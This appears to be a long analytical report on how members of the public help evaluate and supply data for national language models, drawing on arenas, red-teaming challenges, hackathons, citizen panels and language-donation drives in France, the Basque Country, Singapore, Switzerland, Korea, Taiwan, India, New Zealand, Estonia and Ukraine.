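An arena also influences what people ask. Many visitors come to test the models, so they may write shorter and simpler prompts than they normally would. Somebody who usually uses a chatbot to rewrite difficult letters might ask it a riddle instead. Publicity for compar:IA stresses language and culture, which may encourage people to ask about France more often than usual. These questions help developers find out which model understands French customs, but they are poor evidence of what French people mostly use chatbots for.

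Analysts can estimate some of these effects afterwards. In Model AI Assignments' *Ranking Large Language Models with LMArena*, a university exercise, students measure the influence of length and formatting with logistic regression, which amounts to adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g* × *d*))

Here *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *g* is the effect of length on voters, estimated from all the votes. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and the greater length of A's answers accounts for 0.4 of the 0.575 difference between them. If both wrote answers of the same length, the difference would be 0.175, and A would win only about 54 of 100 votes.

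This adjustment can overcorrect. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more of what the person needed, and the regression cannot distinguish such answers from padded ones. It also cannot correct for who votes. The team believes that its visitors are more interested in AI than most people, but it collects no personal details, so it cannot weight the votes to match the population.

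People who want a particular model to win can also try to manipulate an arena's votes.

### The Basque community rates its own model

In the Basque Country, voters directly judged Latxa, an open public model for Basque. A team at HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, adapted it from Meta's Llama 3.1. EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* describes it as a model for citizens and developers that the Basque Government supports.

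*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers opened an arena to all Basque speakers for 14 days. About 1,680 people took part and made 12,890 comparisons. HiTZ's project description, *Latxa-Instruct*, gives the same number of comparisons but only 1,285 participants. The higher figure may include people who registered and never voted, but neither source explains the difference.

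The Basque arena differed from compar:IA in two ways. Participants stated their education and command of Basque before they began, and most reported having a university degree and speaking the language very well or natively. They also judged each pair of answers twice, once for content and once for the quality of the Basque, and could call either comparison a tie. If the two judgements conflicted, they also said which answer was better overall. A voter could therefore record that one answer was more helpful but the other was written in better Basque, which compar:IA's overall vote does not capture.

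The table shows the arena scores and the average results on standard tests in Basque. The number of parameters is in billions (B).

| Model | Content | Language | Overall | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not adapted | 766 | 783 | 722 | 50.8% |
| Latxa 8B, trained on Basque text and instructions in Basque and English | 1047 | 1038 | 1050 | 62.4% |
| Latxa 70B | 1127 | 1083 | 1141 | 77.5% |
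| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 | 1153 | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 | 1188 | 81.5% |

Adapting the small model improved its overall score by 328 points. On the usual scale, the adapted version would win about 87 of 100 votes against the original. Voters rated the Basque of the large model, Latxa 70B, about as highly as that of the two commercial models, but they preferred GPT-4o's content. GPT-4o led Latxa 70B by 47 points overall, or about 57 of 100 votes. Both commercial models are now old, and according to the blogger xezpeleta, HiTZ has since released versions of Latxa based on Alibaba's Qwen.

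The separate judgements showed that Latxa was behind mainly on the content of its answers, so improving its grammar alone would not have closed the gap. A developer with a similar result in France could not have drawn this conclusion, because voters there give only one overall preference.

Votes and test results sometimes differed. Adding instruction examples when adapting a model that already followed English instructions raised arena scores by nearly 100 points but test results only slightly. Claude beat GPT-4o on every test, but voters preferred GPT-4o. It may have been better at the everyday requests they typed in, or they may have liked its style. Across all the models, however, the rankings by votes and by Basque tests were similar (the correlation was above 0.8), so a small language community may not need to organise an arena for every new version.

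The prizes for active participants attracted more people, but some of them voted quickly and carelessly to win, and the researchers had to find and ban them. compar:IA avoids this incentive by offering no prizes.

Sainz and colleagues used the votes only to compare models, not to train Latxa, but they published them for others to train on. Developers of Basque models had previously lacked such data. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes an earlier attempt at preference training for Basque, which had to rely on a machine translation of almost 64,000 English examples rated by GPT-4, an American model. The new collection is much smaller, but Basque speakers wrote the prompts and chose the answers they preferred.

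### Whether the answers differ enough

Voters can choose only between the answers they are shown. Suppose a man writes that he is struggling with a loss, an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). He would find comfort in an answer that spoke of his faith, but both models answer that healing takes time, so his vote cannot show that he wanted an answer about faith.

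Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, investigated how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, participants chose among a default answer from Llama and three answers selected by the researchers, two reflecting opposite values and one balanced.

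The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. People in all five countries varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, all of them gave answers almost exclusively on the secular and self-expression side.

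According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. They took the lowest average score of any model on each of two scales and counted the people who scored at least as high on both. The result measures how narrow the models' range was. It does not mean that the other 59% disliked the answers. The main analysis also left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. The models' bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, so a French arena may have less of a problem than the English figure suggests.

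A further experiment showed that offering answers from many companies' models does not solve the problem of answers being too similar. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations about values, and used a model to pick whichever answer was closer to a chosen value, such as tradition. They then trained Llama models on these choices. When the answers came from 21 models working independently, training had almost no effect. The fine-tuned models came closer to the chosen value than the original only about half the time, as expected by chance. If all the available answers are secular, even the most traditional one is not very traditional, and a model trained on it learns little about tradition.

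The researchers' remedy was to ask a single model to write four answers at once that represented "diverse values". Fine-tuned models then beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. These figures come from a model judge that both made the choices and graded the outcome, and it was wrong in about 14% to 22% of test cases. But it judged both sets of answers, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

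Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including French. In the opening turn of each conversation, people chose from three deliberately varied answers and one default answer. In 44% of comparisons they also explained their choice, which reduces the guesswork about why they preferred an answer.

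At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. compar:IA's data rarely allow this, because visitors write their own prompts and two visitors hardly ever judge the same pair of answers. Its votes can show that people prefer one company's model to another's, but they are much less suited to measuring what share of the French public wants a chatbot to mention faith to a grieving person.

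The French team could add a separate section for disputed questions, where many visitors would see the same question with deliberately different answers. These votes could not count towards the ranking, because the models would have been told to disagree instead of answering as they normally do. Someone would also have to check that the answers covered the main views. The researchers' simple instruction raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, which still left voters with traditional values nothing to choose in the other 40%.

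## Open challenges and public testing events

compar:IA is open all year, and its visitors ask whatever they like. A public challenge has a set task and a closing date. The organiser invites people to work on the task for an afternoon or a few weeks, collects their ratings, fault reports or proposals, and then decides what to do with them.

Suppose the makers of a Dutch language model are worried about how it discusses Zwarte Piet, a figure in the Sinterklaas celebrations traditionally played by white people in black make-up. They could hold a consultation challenge, where the public suggests what the model should say or rates several possible answers. They could hold a red-teaming event, where people question the model to try to make it say something insulting or false. Or they could hold a hackathon, where teams use the model to build something, such as an app that helps towns plan the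 parade.

The consultation would show the developers what people want from the model, and the red teaming would show where it falls short of a standard they have already set. A hackathon provides little direct evidence of either. A team building the parade app might notice an insulting answer, but it would probably just work around the problem.

### Singapore's search for cultural bias

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran an event to find cultural bias in language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology first met in Singapore. They were from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. In December, 308 people from seven countries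 took part online.

At workshops before the event, the experts collected examples of stereotypes, and each country's group voted for the three kinds of bias that concerned it most. Many groups chose gender or geography, but the Indian group put caste first, a category missing from the American bias test that the organisers used as a starting point. The Vietnamese group included age, because people there tend to respect the old and may be prejudiced against the young.

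The participants tested four models: Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, Llama 3.1 from Meta, Aya from the Canadian company Cohere, and SEA-LION, the state-backed model from AI Singapore. Each country's group tested three of them under code names. The organisers asked participants to write as ordinary users would and not to use hacking tricks. Participants flagged answers they thought were biased and gave a reason, and an annotator later accepted or rejected each report. An accepted report earned three points if the tester needed one message to produce the biased answer, two points for two messages and one for three.

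| Round | Answers flagged | Faults accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

The experts found 1,335 faults in half a day, or about 25 each, though IMDA gives about 30. The models tended to associate caregiving with women and business with men, and they spoke more favourably of people from capital cities and richer regions. Questions that invited the models to compliment one group exposed bias particularly well, perhaps because developers train models mainly to avoid insults.

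The main tables combine the results for all four models, so they do not show whether SEA-LION handled Asian cultures better than its American competitors, which a government paying for a regional model would presumably want to know.

### Counting faults and estimating how common they are

IMDA concludes that cultural bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use. The event showed that ordinary-sounding questions can produce biased answers, but not how often they do, because the percentages in the table are shares of flagged answers only. If the experts read 5,000 answers, about 27% contained an accepted fault. If they read 50,000, fewer than 3% did. IMDA mistakenly writes at one point that 55.6% of "all prompts" in English on race, religion and ethnicity led to a fault, but its table shows 115 accepted faults out of 207 flagged answers.

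Even a complete count would not show how often ordinary users get biased answers, because the experts were looking for stereotypes and most people are not. To estimate that rate, a developer could draw 1,000 questions at random from real use and have judges check every answer. If they found 20 biased answers, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%.

Random samples often miss rare faults, however. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 answers, nine out of ten samples of this size would miss it, while a Thai linguist who knows what to look for might find it in minutes. A fault-finding event therefore suits a developer who wants a list of things to fix, but deciding whether a model is good enough for town halls requires a sample of real questions.

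The number of faults in each category, which IMDA suggests developers could use to decide where to strengthen their safeguards, also depends on where people look. Gender bias was the largest category, with 26.1% of accepted faults, mainly because testers submitted more answers about gender (25.8% of all flagged answers). Testers produced 86.1% of faults with a single message, but the scoring system gave them a good reason to look for such faults.

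IMDA also suspects that safeguards work less well outside English, because annotators accepted a larger share of the reports in regional languages. This is plausible, but the two rounds had different judges. People affiliated with IMDA judged the English answers, while an annotator from each country judged the answers in that country's language. These annotators may have been less strict, or better at recognising an insult. Most testers also presumably knew their own language better than English. IMDA acknowledges the effect of language skills and calls its results "indicative signals". It could make the comparison fairer by asking the models the same questions in both languages and having the same bilingual judges assess all the answers.

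IMDA planned to turn the data into automatic tests for cultural bias, and IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was considering a similar event covering more Indian languages. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) adds that such events support the work of an international network of AI safety institutes. Nobody seems to have published evidence that SEA-LION or the other models changed as a result.

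In the second edition, more than 80 people from 14 countries tested whether AI applications leak confidential data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Because the subject had changed, this edition could not show whether bias had decreased.

### Hackathons with the Swiss model

Swiss {ai} Weeks began on 1 September 2025, the day before the release of Apertus, and lasted until 5 October. It consisted of more than 160 events in 24 cities, including talks, workshops and discussions with citizens, according to GGBA's *Swiss {ai} Weeks bring artificial intelligence to 24 cities across Switzerland* (2025). The federal government and companies such as Swisscom and UBS hosted hackathons that used Apertus. The organisers advertised 36-hour hackathons in Geneva, Lausanne and Zurich as open to everyone.

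The hackathons were partly meant as tests. Swisscom (2025) announced that developers could try Apertus and give feedback for future versions. A speaker in Mindstone's *What We Learned from Swiss AI Weeks* recalled that the idea was to run 15 hackathons on the model and "try to break it".

The tasks and prizes encouraged teams to develop ideas and gave them little reason to report a chatbot's faults, such as a one-sided answer about Swiss neutrality. At one Geneva event, teams could choose themes such as a smart shower, a drinks machine or a clean ocean. They then collected ideas and had Apertus summarise them and propose more, according to Swiss {ai} Weeks' *M{ai}ke-athon* (2025). Swiss {ai} Weeks' *AI Made in Switzerland* promised winning teams mentoring and contact with investors.

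Some organisers did ask for opinions. DINAcon's *Inference Utility*, a project page for a hack night, asked beginners to try Apertus and spend five minutes on a user satisfaction survey. The results do not seem to be public. The best-known criticism came from outside the events and concerned facts, not values. Swissinfo reported that some users called the model "unusable". A journalist quoted by SwissCommunity mocked its claim that Chillon Castle, on Lake Geneva, was originally a small fortified village on a rock in the middle of the lake.

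When EPFL announced version 1.5, it did not explain whose feedback on the first release the team had used or what the team had changed in response. The new version reasons better and follows instructions more reliably. These improvements would address some of the complaints, but the engineers would surely have wanted to make them even without the feedback.

Participants' opinions on values are less likely to have changed the model. In slides from May 2026, when version 1.5 was in training, Schlag described the behaviour of Apertus as "trained without direct human feedback". Several open models judged its answers against the charter, and there is no public sign that the team reworded the charter after the hackathons. Schlag also listed "communal red-teaming" as a step in the release cycle, but did not name an event or say who takes part.

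The new series, Hack Apertus, starts with an online round from 1 to 16 October 2026 that is open to anyone in the world. Two-day events in six Swiss cities follow, and the final is in St. Gallen on 14 May 2027. Teams are to build reusable applications that organisations can run on their own computers, according to Hack Apertus' *Build on Apertus*, which does not mention collecting ratings or fault reports. The organisers could easily collect these by giving every team a short form for bad answers, and the developers might still be able to use the reports for version 2.0.

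### South Korea's citizen panel

In South Korea, members of the public helped decide which companies' models the state would continue to support. The government's Independent AI Foundation Model project is a tournament that began with five teams in August 2025 and eliminated two the following January. One of the two, Naver Cloud, had used parts of Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Korean news site Wikitree. Four teams competed in the second stage, including Motif Technologies, a start-up that was not among the original five.

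For this stage, the science ministry recruited members of the public and drew 200 by lot, with quotas for sex and age (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). The 185 who took part rated each model from 1 to 5, and their ratings counted for 10 of the 100 points. A panel of 49 heads of AI start-ups controlled another 15 points. The quotas made the citizens' panel more like the population in sex and age, but could not remove self-selection.

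The last row of the table is calculated from Kim's figures.

| Part of the evaluation (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Start-up heads (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Citizens (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
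| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Total without start-up heads and citizens (75) | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 |

Motif had the best result on the international benchmark but came last overall and left the competition. The government explained that Motif's technology was outstanding but its usability was rated relatively low, according to *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026), which uses the project's Korean nickname. Each of the other teams is to receive about 1,000 advanced processors for the third stage.

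Motif would still have finished last if only the citizens' points or only the start-up heads' points were removed. Without both panels' points, LG would have been last and Motif second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage.

The citizens also had less influence than their nominal 10 points out of 100. The lowest possible rating, 1 out of 5, still earned a team 2 points, so no team could lose more than 8. In practice, the citizens' favourite finished only 1.9 points ahead of Motif, while the international benchmark separated the best and worst teams by 4.1 points.

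Han and Kim questioned the weights because Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the international benchmark shrank to 4 points in the final score. But that happens to any test with a maximum of 25 points, and according to the ministry the teams had raised no objection to the criteria beforehand. Motif's complaint about the panels is stronger. It argued that people who know who made each model may prefer a famous company to a start-up, and SK and LG are household names in Korea. Code names, as in Singapore, would have prevented this. The start-up heads also rated the models on websites built by the teams, so a clumsy website may have lowered Motif's score.

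A rating from 1 to 5 also provides very little information about how a model should behave. A citizen who gave Motif a 2 might have disliked its Korean, its speed or its answer to a question about Japanese colonial rule. Motif asked for the detailed results so that companies could use them to improve their models. The panel had some influence over which models received public money, but its members couldn't explain through the ratings what they wanted from the models.

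### Choices for the organiser

The wording of the task largely determines what people will contribute. When Canada consulted the public on its national AI strategy in October 2025, the survey emphasised economic benefits over harms and allowed only 30 days for replies, according to FIPA (2026), a Canadian privacy group. The criticism accompanied the launch of a rival consultation, so it comes from an interested party, but the problem it describes is common. Cosine, a British company, has invited public input on a planned "sovereign" model, and asks mainly which tasks the model should perform and where current models fall short. It provides no obvious place to comment on, for example, how the model discusses Scottish independence.

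Prizes attract people who would not otherwise take part, but participants will focus on whatever earns the prize. The Basque arena had to ban people who voted carelessly to win its prizes. If every fault earns the same reward, testers may submit one stereotype in twenty slightly different versions. Singapore's organisers tried to prevent this with bonus points for covering several kinds of bias and for original approaches. A consultation has no right answer to reward, so it is better to pay everyone the same for their time.

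Each additional language requires testers and judges. In Singapore, the Indian experts tested only Hindi and English. Tamil, an official language of Singapore, was available only in the online round. With such limited testing, faults that affect speakers of smaller languages can easily go unnoticed. An organiser with little money could recruit testers through a language donation drive, where speakers are already contributing recordings or texts.

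Judges need to know the culture, but even then they may disagree about what counts as a fault. In one example that IMDA published, a Vietnamese answer about why some people consider women unsuited to leadership attributed this view partly to prejudice. The tester still objected that the answer assumed women were unsuitable and justified the assumption. Another reader might well have found the answer reasonable. Annotators marked only 17 of the 2,209 flagged answers from the in-person event as disputed, but this is weak evidence of agreement if only one person judged each answer. Having two people judge each answer independently would better show the organiser how often people disagree. The 2026 event on data leaks avoided this problem because a tester either obtained the hidden text or did not.

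Finally, the organiser has to decide what to publish. On 18 August 2026, the Korean ministry announced which teams had advanced but withheld their scores. Park complained that the reasons for the result were difficult to verify (*Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, 2026). The ministry had worried that a ranking would stigmatise the weaker teams, but it gave in to criticism two days later and named the winner of each category (Money Today, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, 2026). The ministry released the full scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

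After a fault-finding event, the organiser should publish the accepted faults, what the developers did about each one and whether it reappeared when they retested the model. The organiser should keep some of the event's questions secret until the retest, because developers can train a model to answer published questions well without correcting the underlying bias.

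## Collecting language and cultural knowledge from speakers

Votes and fault reports can show developers that a model writes bad Māori or gets a local custom wrong, but they do not supply the right words. Suppose someone asks two chatbots for the word for "vacuum cleaner" in Võro, a dialect of southern Estonia, and both make one up. Whichever answer gets the vote, someone who knows Võro still has to tell the developers that the real word is *pudsunudsija*.

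Speakers can supply several kinds of material, and each suits a different fault.

| What speakers give | Fault it can help to correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Speech software mishears the language or an accent | Software that learned from young city people mishears an elderly villager |
| Texts | The model lacks vocabulary or cultural knowledge | An Estonian model cannot complete the first line of a famous novel |
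| Dialect words and their meanings | The model uses a word that means something else locally | One Chinese word means "potato" in China and "peanut" in Taiwan |
| Example answers | The model knows the language but replies in a tone that nobody uses | A friendly question in Swiss German gets a reply that sounds like a tax form |
| Test questions | Developers do not notice the fault | Nobody has asked the model for a word in Võro |

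Recordings can help train a text-based language model only after they are transcribed. People first transcribe some of them by hand, and engineers use the audio and transcripts to train speech recognition software, which can then transcribe the rest of the archive. This is most useful for languages that people speak more than they write. In many colonised communities, outsiders who were not native speakers wrote most of the early texts, so old recordings may be a better source than old books.

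### Taiwan's state corpus

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) collects texts in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and offers them to anyone who trains AI models. When the corpus opened on 24 December 2025, more than 200 government agencies had contributed 600 million tokens, according to MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* The contributors included the Ministry of Culture and the Ministry of Education, which supplied dictionaries of Taiwanese, Hakka and Mandarin. By December 2026 the corpus had grown to 6.5 billion tokens in more than 8,000 datasets, according to 蕃新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026).

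Before the corpus existed, TAIDE's engineers had to find material themselves. The Control Yuan (監察院), a state body that investigates government failings, found that they had only 58 public-sector datasets. Only 2% of government websites carried a notice allowing the team to copy their text directly.

In mashdigi's *The Department of Data Science and Technology has launched the Beta version*, an official explains the purpose of the corpus with the word *tudou* (土豆), which means "potato" in China but "peanut" in Taiwan. A chatbot that learned its Chinese from mainland websites could therefore give a Taiwanese cook the wrong recipe. But Newtalk's *讓AI讀書算犯法？* (2026) lists calling peanuts *tudou* among the mistakes that a model with a Taiwanese perspective would avoid. The use of *tudou* for peanuts comes from the Taiwanese language, and people speaking Mandarin in Taiwan also say *huasheng*.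 A dictionary can list both words, but speakers are needed to explain who would use each one and when.

However, the corpus consists almost entirely of documents that agencies already had, so it is much more a release of government data than a form of citizen participation. According to Newtalk, only 1% of the material came from outside government in October 2026.

Its size is also a poor guide to how much Taiwanese culture it contains. More than half of the tokens, about 3.5 billion, come from the environment ministry, which supplied research on subjects such as water quality and climate. The Hakka material that MODA announced in July 2026 came to about 20 million tokens, or 0.3% of the December total. Under the rules in 數位發展部's *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026), MODA awards its prizes for contributors to those who upload the most tokens, and the environment ministry came first among central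 agencies. Private individuals may enter too, but a woman with an hour of her grandmother's stories in Taiwanese has no chance of winning, although the stories may be much harder to replace than another report on water quality.

The people who use the corpus have different priorities. 聯合新聞網 reported that by August 2026 the ministry had approved 59 applicants, including 20 companies and 22 schools, and that the clearest demand was for the education ministry's dictionaries. TAIDE's engineers had also applied and planned to use the corpus for the model's next version.

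The licence is probably the easiest part for other countries to copy. Some of the material is open to everyone. To use the rest, developers prove their identity, explain their plans and wait about a week for approval. They may then copy and edit the texts for training without negotiating with each owner. In return, they must name the source, label the model's output as AI-generated and make sure it is not "substantially similar" to the original texts. Under its application rules, the ministry accepts foreign applicants and can review applications faster for anyone who has contributed material.

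In September 2026 the ministry began asking publishers and authors for their work, and the minister donated two of his own books. Contributors receive no payment but can withdraw their texts later, according to 聯合新聞網's *主權AI拚在地化 數發部啟動民間語料徵集、22億 Tokens 再擴充*. Contributors should know before they sign that withdrawal removes a book from the corpus, but not from a model already trained on it. One of the most useful donations so far may be the public broadcaster's transcripts of programmes in Taiwanese, which record everyday speech.

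Some citizens have started their own projects. Taiwan.md, a website founded by the artist Wu Che-yu, publishes articles about Taiwan mainly so that the big commercial models will learn from them. Volunteers gather and edit the articles with AI tools, and the site had 1,123 of them in October 2026. Wu told Newtalk that the team drops anything that might infringe copyright. He has reason to be careful, because in 2025 the Central News Agency brought a criminal complaint against a doctoral student who had shared a free collection of traditional Chinese texts containing 140,000 of the agency's articles. The student apologised and they settled.

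Copyright also makes it harder to get Taiwanese texts into foreign models. The digital minister once asked companies such as Google why they did not use more Taiwanese text. According to 邱, they answered that there was more mainland text and that using it carried less risk of a lawsuit. If this is right, Taiwan's stricter protection of its authors has reduced how much of their work is used to train the models that most Taiwanese people use.

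### Donation drives in India and New Zealand

India invites individuals to contribute directly through Bhasha Daan ("language donation"). It is part of Bhashini, a government programme that develops translation and speech software for Indian languages. Volunteers can read sentences aloud, write down what they hear, contribute text, do tasks with images and check what others have submitted. They earn badges from bronze to platinum.

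In August 2025, Bhashini's *Bhasha Daan* had 7,795 participants in its listening tasks, 7,081 in speaking, 4,132 in writing and 3,153 in the image tasks. One person may have done several kinds of task, so these figures can't be added to get a total. The speaking tasks averaged only about 320 participants for each of India's 22 official languages, and probably had far fewer for the smaller ones.

Researchers who recruit speakers themselves can reach more people and choose whom they record. *IndicVoices* (2024), an Indian speech collection, set quotas for gender, age, education and location, and recorded 16,237 people in 22 languages. Its organisers also wanted unscripted talk and background noise. Unscripted talk is especially useful for a language model because someone reading a given sentence aloud contributes an accent but no new words.

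In New Zealand, a small radio station recruited more people, relative to the number of speakers, than the Indian state did. Te Hiku Media, which belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north, wanted software that could transcribe its archive. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases. NVIDIA puts the result at more than 300 hours of speech, while Te Hiku's own researchers put it at nearly 400. About 190,000 people can hold a conversation in Māori, so the sign-ups were equal to 1.3% of them. The same share of India's Hindi speakers would be several million people.

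Te Hiku attributes its success in collecting data to the trust it has built in Māori communities. The station has broadcast in Māori since the 1990s, many of its listeners would have known the people asking, and it promised to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. The short deadline may also have helped. A ministry cannot quickly build that kind of trust, but it could pay a local station or language association to run the drive and let it set the conditions.

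For later versions of its software, the station had language experts, rather than volunteers, transcribe recordings from the archive. At first the experts had no common spelling, so they wrote guidelines on matters such as numbers and unfamiliar phrases. One person transcribed each recording, and a senior expert reviewed the result. Volunteers can quickly provide many voices, but a drive that also collects transcripts should budget for this slower work.

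### Who controls the recordings

Bhasha Daan's contributors help build an open repository, whereas Te Hiku refuses to release its data openly. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the station's account, explains this refusal through the Māori concept of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku considers itself the caretaker of the recordings, not their owner, and believes it has duties to the speakers, their ancestors and their descendants. Under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from. Outsiders can ask for access, and Te Hiku decides according to Māori custom.

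The main argument against open release is that equal access does not produce equal benefits. A technology company can turn an open dataset into a product within months, but most Māori don't have the money or computers to do so. They might then have to buy back their own language as a service. Te Hiku's licence states that by simply making the data open, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". The comparison with colonisation has a historical basis, since the authorities tried for generations to replace Māori with English.

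Consent is another reason. OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper can transcribe Māori, and Willison (2023) quotes a Te Hiku project asking where OpenAI got its indigenous data and who gave it the right to build something from them and release the result. An elder's consent to a radio interview in 1992, for example, did not cover training an American company's software. Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, according to Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Te Hiku's head, Peter-Lucas Jones, argued that it is "up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori".

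There is also a strong case for open release, because it lets a university, a start-up or a hospital add a language to its software without negotiating with anyone. PIB, the Indian government's press office, describes this as the aim of Bhasha Daan. Project Vaani, an Indian research project, plans to release more than 150,000 hours of speech from about a million people, according to its *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*. Open data also remains available if the organisation that made it loses its funding, and outsiders can find mistakes in it.

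Letting communities control their recordings has another drawback for a national model. The Apertus team publishes its training data, so it could not include recordings whose guardians forbid publication. If every small community refused, the most transparent models would be trained on the least material from small languages. Companies that are less careful about permission would keep improving their products, and speakers would probably use them anyway.

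The case for releasing language data openly depends on whose data they are. Taxpayers have already paid for a ministry's dictionaries, so there is little reason to restrict access to them. There is more reason to restrict interviews with elders, because they contain family histories and open release cannot be undone, while a community that keeps control of them can still share them later.

Some arrangements fall between the two. In 2024, Te Hiku gained access to broadcast recordings on conditions set out in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). Nobody may profit from the access or reuse the recordings in ways the parties have not agreed to. The conditions also require a review of whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and transcribing old names. A developer who accepted this last condition would have to show contributors what their recordings had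 achieved. Context also reports a proposal for an indigenous data cooperative, which would pay communities for their data.

A community can make useful software from its recordings without handing them over, as Te Hiku has done. Its speech recogniser for Māori and New Zealand English has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion in the large version of Whisper, so a small organisation can afford to train it. A general chatbot costs far more, and a community would probably have to work with a larger partner to build one.

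### Testing what a model knows about its country

In February 2026 the Estonian public broadcaster ERR put 20 questions about Estonian language and cultural history to six models. Five were free versions of commercial chatbots. The sixth, which two universities and the Institute of the Estonian Language are developing, is a version of Meta's Llama trained further on open Estonian texts. xAI's Grok did best and the Estonian model came last, ERR's *Experiment* reported.

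One question required the models to complete the first sentence of *Kevade* ("Spring"), a novel by Oskar Luts that Estonians read at school. In the book, lessons have already begun when Arno and his father arrive at the schoolhouse. The Estonian model's answer was that the schoolhouse had already burned down.

Kairit Sirts, a language technologist at the University of Tartu, explained that the model would need to have been trained on the novel to get this right, and that copyright makes books difficult to use. But Luts died in 1953, so the copyright in the original text should have expired at the end of 2023. If so, the developers need a clean digital copy, which a library or a few volunteers could supply. More recent classics are harder to use. The Estonian team had about a hundredth of the data behind the leading commercial models, and Sirts does not expect an open model to catch up with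 the commercial ones.

Grok was the model that recognized *pudsunudsija*. Sirts suggested it may have learned such words from posts on X, Musk's social network, though nobody outside the company knows. If she is right, Võro speakers contributed their dialect to Grok's training without being asked.

The result is a warning to governments that expect a national model to know the national culture best. The Estonian model still has a purpose, because its developers mainly want a model that a hospital or ministry can run on its own computers without sending data abroad. The trial was also tiny, and a model that answers 15 of 20 questions correctly could plausibly get anywhere from 53% to 89% right on a longer test of the same kind. Some questions hardly tested Estonian. One asked how many vowels are in *jäääär* ("edge of the ice"), which Sirts considered a counting problem.

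Ukraine has a larger and more permanent test. In August 2026 its digital ministry, the Ukrainian Catholic University and the language technology group lang-uk launched a national leaderboard for language models. According to Delo.ua's *Іспит на знання мови*, the leaderboard tests translation, summaries, document search, logic, mathematics and following complicated instructions, with questions at the level of the school-leaving exam. Most of these tasks measure whether a model can work in Ukrainian rather than what it knows about Ukraine, such as the customs of a Carpathian village. The organisers plan to add ethics and government tasks such as administrative procedures.

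Specialists wrote these tests. ERR's journalists drafted the Estonian questions, and the Ukrainian team combined existing tests from language technologists with new ones. This is still much better than translating an English test by machine. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, advises against that method and found clear differences in quality when native speakers had taken part.

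Human translation doesn't guarantee good data either. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), Duncan, Leoni and colleagues examined the Māori part of two widely used test collections, for which professional translators had translated sentences from Wikipedia. The translator had rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" as *taumaha*, which describes something physically or emotionally heavy. Only four speakers seemed to have recorded the sentences, and two of them pronounced Māori poorly. The texts mentioned Māori people four times, each time in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. A model that repeated the mistakes in such a test could score well on it.

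Ordinary speakers could contribute knowledge that specialists overlook. A journalist in Tallinn will think of *Kevade* but perhaps not of what people on the island of Saaremaa call a particular fish. Speakers also notice when a correct answer is worded unnaturally. The Basque arena addressed this problem by having voters rate language separately from content. An organiser could ask each contributor for a question, an answer and the place where they learned it. Two other people from the same area would then answer the question without seeing the contributor's answer. If all three agreed, the question could go into the test. If people from different regions disagreed, the test could accept several answers.

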